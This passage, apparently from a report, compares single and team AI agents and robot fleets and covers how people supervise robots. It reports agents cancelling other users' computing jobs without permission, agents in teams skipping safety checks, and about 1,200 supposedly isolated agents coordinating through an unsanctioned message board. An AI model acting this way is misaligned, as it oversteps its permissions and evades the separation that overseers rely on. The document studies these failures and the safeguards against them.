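The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and could have been due to chance. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap with only one model.

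They also tried to repair the teams. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team.

| Change | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 13 points, possibly by chance |
| Manager writes a safety document first | 15 points |
| One programmer becomes safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points |

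The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The combination of lead and document was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

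### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

All of those agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a limited resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with teams in which each user had an agent, across 77 scenarios and five models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it shows the share of urgent patients handled correctly.

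| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user, able to exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders or made bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied by setting. In the computing teams, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew from four users to sixteen, from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. At the clinic, the necessary facts had often arrived, but the agent still didn't book the patient. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent committed to the order, it had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

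Messaging didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange messages had a success rate of 81.0%, compared with 69.5% for teams that could, on the same cases. The teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score, so a supervisor who looked only at that score would usually have judged them to be better.

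Each setting needed its own remedy. The computing teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead told to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. For the group orders, a lead did not help, but blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages did. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% without any change.

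### What may not carry over to robots

These results don't apply to ordinary warehouse fleets, because a carrier that follows routes makes no judgement about what it is responsible for. They are relevant to designs such as CoMuRoS and DynaHMRC, in which every robot has its own language model. The numbers won't carry over even to these designs, because the researchers deliberately built conflicts into the tasks and because robots are harder to test than software. Software agents can easily rerun a complete program, whereas testing a complete robot fleet occupies the floor and may break things. That difficulty could make robots' planners check the whole job even less often.

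The two studies also fit different workplaces. A warehouse has one owner, who can appoint a coordinator. A hospital where several suppliers run their own fleets is closer to *Worse Together*, because each supplier's software prioritises that supplier's robots and there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a coordinator.

The results favour a generalist whose single controller handles the whole job, because it cannot leave the checking to another controller. That advantage disappears once several generalists share a job. A fleet of specialists can gain much of the same advantage if one program or person is responsible for the complete result and can stop any robot. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its team, as in the experiments, makes responsibility clear but tends to miss the same faults as the team.

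### General ability as a patchwork

Groups can also acquire abilities that nobody planned. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which is that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general, instead of in a single system. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and an orchestrator combines the results, so the group can write a financial report that no member could write alone.

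This is close to Drexler's services model, which the paper cites. But Drexler mostly describes arrangements that people design, while the DeepMind researchers worry about general ability that arises without anyone intending or noticing it. This ability might build up slowly as agents with new skills join the network, or arrive suddenly with a better orchestrator. People could also be part of the patchwork, for example by doing the physical work. Robots could presumably do that work too.

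A single system can take a test, but a network has no obvious moment at which to test it. The paper proposes watching for several signs:

- The group routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve, across a broad range of subjects.
- The hardest problems that the best combinations of agents can solve become rapidly harder.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
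- A stable, closely connected cluster forms within the network, which the researchers call an "intelligence core".

Every specialised warehouse fleet does jobs that no single member can do, so the important part of the first sign is breadth. The third sign may be the most useful for robots. A fleet manager could record each new combination of machines that completes an unfamiliar kind of task, as when Go2 sat down so that Waffle could reach its back. A person could review the list every week.

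The paper then proposes four layers of safeguards, designed for agents that trade services in a controlled market.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Limited connections to the outside world, permissions tied to an agent's role, automatic halts when activity surges |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to interrupt it |
| Monitoring | Human overseers with authority to intervene, tools for tracing the cause of an incident |
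| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on how much power one group can gather |

An agent is harder to interrupt in a network because it may already have passed work to others. The paper therefore recommends that the stop function track every delegated task. Stopping the planner in a robot fleet would similarly require cancelling the orders that robots have already received.

Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. By the same arithmetic as for the ten robots, if each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four miss one in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that affects every layer, such as a flaw in a model that the monitor, the guardrail and the other layers all use, all four miss about one in 100. Tomašev and colleagues also note that agents in a network may be copies of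 one base model, which could reduce misalignment within the group. It could also give every layer the same weakness.

Most of these safeguards exist only as proposals. The researchers suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can see messages between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's internal reasoning. This is plausible as long as the messages stay on monitored channels. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) accept the general approach but warn that agents that each pass a safety audit can still drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They cite experiments in which agents divided up a market without being told to. They propose a public set of rules, enforced while the agents run, that sets out who may act, what others can observe and which actions bring penalties.

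### Collusion between isolated agents

Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile depends on conditions that designers control, including how many systems there are and how they can communicate. A real incident has now tested some of these conditions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

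This is strong evidence against relying on the number of agents or on untested separation between them. It doesn't refute Drexler's whole argument, because these agents worked on the same kind of task and had every reason to cooperate, whereas his design relies on agents with different histories and opposing roles. But many robot fleets would resemble the OpenAI agents more than his design.

Robots might also pass messages through a shared map or notes in task records. A company that relies on keeping its planner and monitor apart should search those places for unexpected messages and have someone try to pass a message between the two before trusting the separation.

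## How many robots people can supervise

A robot that gets stuck or reports a fault often has to wait for a person, so the size of a fleet depends partly on how many robots one person can manage. Roboticists call this number fan-out. A company that replaces 20 generalists with 100 specialists won't necessarily need five times as many supervisors, because the workload depends on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes.

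### The standard estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base their estimate on two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot works acceptably without anyone's attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person then needs to get it working again, including the time spent thinking. Each robot uses *IT* / (*NT* + *IT*) of the person's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is

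fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

A robot that runs unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help uses a sixth of a person's time, which gives a fan-out of 10/2 + 1 = 6. The 1 is the robot the person is helping while the other five run.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time. If the robot in the example drove at half speed and ran for 20 minutes between stops, its fan-out would rise to 11, but the ten robots running at any moment would do only as much work as five at full speed.

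*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a similar formula to find the smallest number of robot arms that keeps one operator constantly busy. That makes sense for collecting training data, but a safety supervisor with no spare time can't respond to an emergency.

### Queues and lost context

Six robots fit one person's schedule only if they stop one after another at regular intervals, but real stops are irregular. The table is based on a standard queueing calculation with the same averages, which assumes that both times vary randomly and follow exponential distributions.

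| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before help begins | Robots running unattended, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 minutes | 4.9 |

Going from six robots to ten adds less than one running robot, and the wait triples.

The operator also has to recall what each robot was doing. If this adds a minute to every intervention, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 4.3. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added three sources of waiting to a simulation of unmanned aircraft: the time to reorient and interact, queues, and delays from the operator losing track of the situation. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because of the last of these. A 67% reduction would leave the operator in the example with two robots instead of six.

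The problem can also make itself worse. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact* that busier operators were slower to attend to a vehicle that needed them.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and people handled even fewer when their estimates were further from the robot's real ability. For example, if a robot can work alone for 10 minutes but the operator trusts it for only 4, the operator will keep interrupting it and, at 2 minutes per check, can manage only three robots.

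### What experiments have found

Early experiments found limits close to the one in the example. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in a simulated search task from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots.

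Harder tasks reduce the number of robots one person can supervise. *Plan or not* (2014) measured this number, called fan-out, in a search-and-rescue experiment. It was 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't, so each robot took about 43% of a participant's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't.

*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one operator guiding robots that pushed objects in cluttered scenes. Guiding four robots in parallel reduced the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer, fewer attempts succeeded, and the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the operator.

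The largest number comes from military field exercises. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that one trained commander completed missions with 100 ground and aerial robots of different kinds. As Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* explains, the commander chose a "play" for a group of robots and adjusted it, much as an American football quarterback does, rather than steering each robot. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

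Group commands therefore let one person direct far more robots than the formula suggests. But a swarm can complete its mission even if some of its robots fail, so these results don't show that one person can notice when a particular robot goes wrong.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what people notice. The researchers showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after an increase of eight or more. They still tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number stayed the same. As the researchers acknowledge, software could easily flag a missing drone, so the test measures people's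 capacity to keep track of a group rather than their skill at supervising it. The results do suggest that a supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's robots will be least reliable just after the handover.

### Mixed fleets and changing jobs

The same arithmetic works for a mixed fleet if one adds up how much of the operator's time each robot needs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance in this spirit to find which robot teams one person could feasibly manage. Suppose a warehouse has these robots:

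| Robot | Runs unattended | Needs help | Share of operator's time | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 58 minutes | 2 minutes | 1/30 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Picking arm | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1/6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Humanoid | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

These eight robots would take up all of one operator's time. If switching from a carrier's lost position to an arm's bad grip adds a minute to each intervention, the robots need about 126% of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich list this kind of memory load among the limits on fan-out, since a person can keep only a few mental models active at once.

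Supervisors of identical generalists have only one kind of machine to learn, but each robot can still fail differently depending on its job. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help a single robot as it learned four tasks, and estimated that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% of the time on a task involving a disk and 30.8% on one involving a test tube. At those rates, one operator would be fully occupied by about 118 robots on the disk task or 32 on the test tube task. A company that moves its generalists to a new job may therefore need to change its number of supervisors. These figures are averages, so several robots could still need help at the same moment.

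### Remote support today

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin, says one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 sidewalk delivery robots in Seoul, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the robots needed about an eighth as many interventions per delivery as at the start. They drive more than 7,000 km a month autonomously, so the remaining 0.8% of their distance, where they need human help, is about 56 km a month.

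The robots improved, but the operators' job also changed. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is therefore higher partly because operators watch less.

The American company Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots, says that replacing hand-written navigation rules with one learned model reduced supervisors' interventions by a third (Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). The article doesn't specify whether the company counted interventions per hour or per kilometre, which matters because the robots also drove over 50% faster in difficult, crowded places.

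Counting only remote operators can also understate how much human work the robots need. Fieldwork reported in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that field staff quietly followed apparently autonomous delivery robots along their routes. Shop workers had to load the robots, check a separate app and respond to repeated alerts.

Driverless cars operate on a larger scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 rides an hour for each assistant on duty. The assistants answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them, and a car can reject their advice.

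Outsiders can't check how much human help driverless cars need. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Makers of humanoid robots don't publish this figure either.

The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds each way and an operator who takes a second to react, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.6 metres before a remote stop command reaches it. This is one more reason to keep protective stops on the robot itself.

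### When every robot asks at once

If all six robots in the first example stop together and each needs two minutes of help, the last waits ten minutes for help to begin. With 20 robots, the last waits 38 minutes. The fan-out estimate does not show this risk because it uses averages, and a single event can make many robots need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two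 minutes. Fire engines and buses got stuck behind some of the cars.

The backlog also delayed emergency dispatchers. One spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)), and the city's dispatchers called it 31 times in total (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

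Waymo's remedy is to tell the whole fleet about power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people would then check fewer decisions when conditions are unusual. A warehouse could instead send an operator's answer to every robot that asks the same question, such as whether a new row of pallets is a permanent obstacle. This would save a lot of time, but a wrong answer would also go to every robot that asked.

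Identical generalists are especially likely to need help with the same problem at the same time. In a specialised fleet, a blocked aisle might stop only the carriers at first, though the arms would soon run out of shelves to work on.

### What an overseer can see

If a customer's order arrives one jar short, a specialised fleet's records might show that the unloader set down a full carton at 14:02, a carrier collected the shelf unit at 14:20 and the arm logged 11 jars instead of 12. A supervisor can see at which step the jar disappeared and which machine to inspect. If one humanoid did the entire job, there may be no handover to check, but a single video might show the jar rolling under the conveyor, which is much easier to understand than three logs.

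The reason for the mistake may be hard to find with either design. The arm's learned controller could have caused it to drop the jar, and the arm's log would contain only the miscount. A humanoid might give a reason in words, but not necessarily the real one. Fleet records offer more of an advantage when the fault lies between machines than when it lies inside one of them.

Robots also produce far more records than a supervisor can read. If 100 robots each report their state every 30 seconds, the longest interval that VDA 5050 allows, a supervisor receives 12,000 messages an hour. A learned controller that makes 50 movements a second produces 180,000 movements an hour from one robot. These records help an investigator who already has a question, such as where the jar went, but they don't help a supervisor decide what to investigate.

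### Monitors and alarms

Automatic monitors can read every message, but even accurate ones produce mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a monitor checks each of 100 robots once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, or six times an hour. If one real problem occurs each hour and the monitor detects 90% of them, only about 13% of its alarms are real. A stricter threshold might reduce false alarms to 0.6 an hour, so that half of all alarms are real, but detect only 60% of real problems.

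Ranking alarms helps an operator who can't deal with all of them. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) studies how software could calculate where an operator's attention should go, since reaching an urgent task too late can have catastrophic results. A good ranking has to account for what happens if an alarm waits, so a carrier that has blocked a fire exit for 20 seconds should come before one that has been stuck in an empty aisle for ten minutes.

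However, ranking alarms one at a time can hide a shared fault, because five minor alarms with the same cause may all rank near the bottom. So the software should also group alarms by what the robots share.

Ranking does not help when a problem raises no alarm. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* notes that people often saw a robot heading into a dead end before the robot detected any problem. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes robots designed to explore underground with very little human involvement. At their first field event, the supervisor noticed that they were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places, and the team later added ways for the supervisor to take control.

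An operator who only answers requests would have less chance to catch such errors. Patel and Pinciroli (2019) describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators perform worse because they aren't engaged in the task or aware of its state. Cummings and Mitchell found that loss of awareness limited capacity even in a highly automated system where people handled only exceptions. A company could reduce this risk by having operators inspect a few randomly chosen robots every hour, including robots that report no problems. The inspections would take time, so fan-out would be lower.

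### One robot, one type, one zone or the whole site

A supervisor who sees something wrong must then decide how much of the fleet to stop. Suppose a warehouse has 40 carriers and 8 picking arms, spread evenly over four zones, and handles 4,000 items an hour. A person must spend two minutes checking each robot before it restarts.

| Pause | Output lost per hour | Checks before restart | Main drawback |
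|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | About 100 items | 2 minutes | It may block an aisle |
| All eight arms | All 4,000 items | 16 minutes | Carriers queue at the workstations |
| One zone (12 robots) | 1,000 items, plus trips that cross it | 24 minutes | The same fault may exist in other zones |
| Whole site | All 4,000 items | 96 minutes | Robots may block exits and loads may be left in the air |

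Pausing a single robot is right for a jammed wheel but useless against a bad update. Pausing one type of robot suits a fault in a shared controller. Here, pausing the arms stops output because every order needs one, but the carriers can still clear the aisles. Pausing a zone makes sense when the problem is confined to one place, such as a spill or an injured person. A site-wide pause is the safest choice if an intruder may control the fleet manager, but the supervisor then needs a way to stop the robots without going through the fleet manager.

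If 48 identical generalists did all the work, pausing that type would pause the whole site. The company could still divide the robots by job or software version. If it kept some on the previous version, those could continue working while the others were paused.

Stopping many robots at once also requires a plan for where they end up. Waymo paused its service during the power cut by telling cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes show why the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue, needs a minimum standard. For warehouse robots, that standard could require them to lower any load, keep doorways clear and, if they are humanoid, sit down.

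### Who is responsible

When a robot has a problem, its maker, the integrator that installed it and the company that operates it may each control part of the response. If a robot gets stuck in a hospital corridor, the maker's remote staff might be able to see through its camera and the integrator might have the traffic schedule, but only a nurse in the corridor could push it aside. Each could reasonably wait for another to act. Researchers have found a similar diffusion of responsibility among AI agents.

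San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. The officials said removing them wasn't the city's job.

Remote advice makes responsibility harder to assign. Every company in the Markey investigation claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo was responsible for the assistant, the car and the remote-assistance procedure, but in a warehouse each could be the responsibility of a different firm.

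Fleet records can help establish which firm's machine made a mistake, but if the fault occurs at a handover between machines, each supplier may blame the other. A generalist has fewer suppliers, though responsibility may still be divided among the developer of the model, the integrator that set its limits and the person who gave the instruction. Under the EU's machinery regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so an operator that teaches its humanoid a new job could take on those obligations without expecting to.

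Contracts can settle much of this in advance. They should name one person on each shift who can stop any robot on the site without asking its supplier. They should also specify who pays for the lost output, because a supervisor who fears the bill may wait too long to stop a robot, as well as who moves a stopped robot and how quickly the maker must answer a call. The site's own staff need a way to move the robot in the meantime, since the maker's hotline may be busy with other customers whose robots have the same fault.
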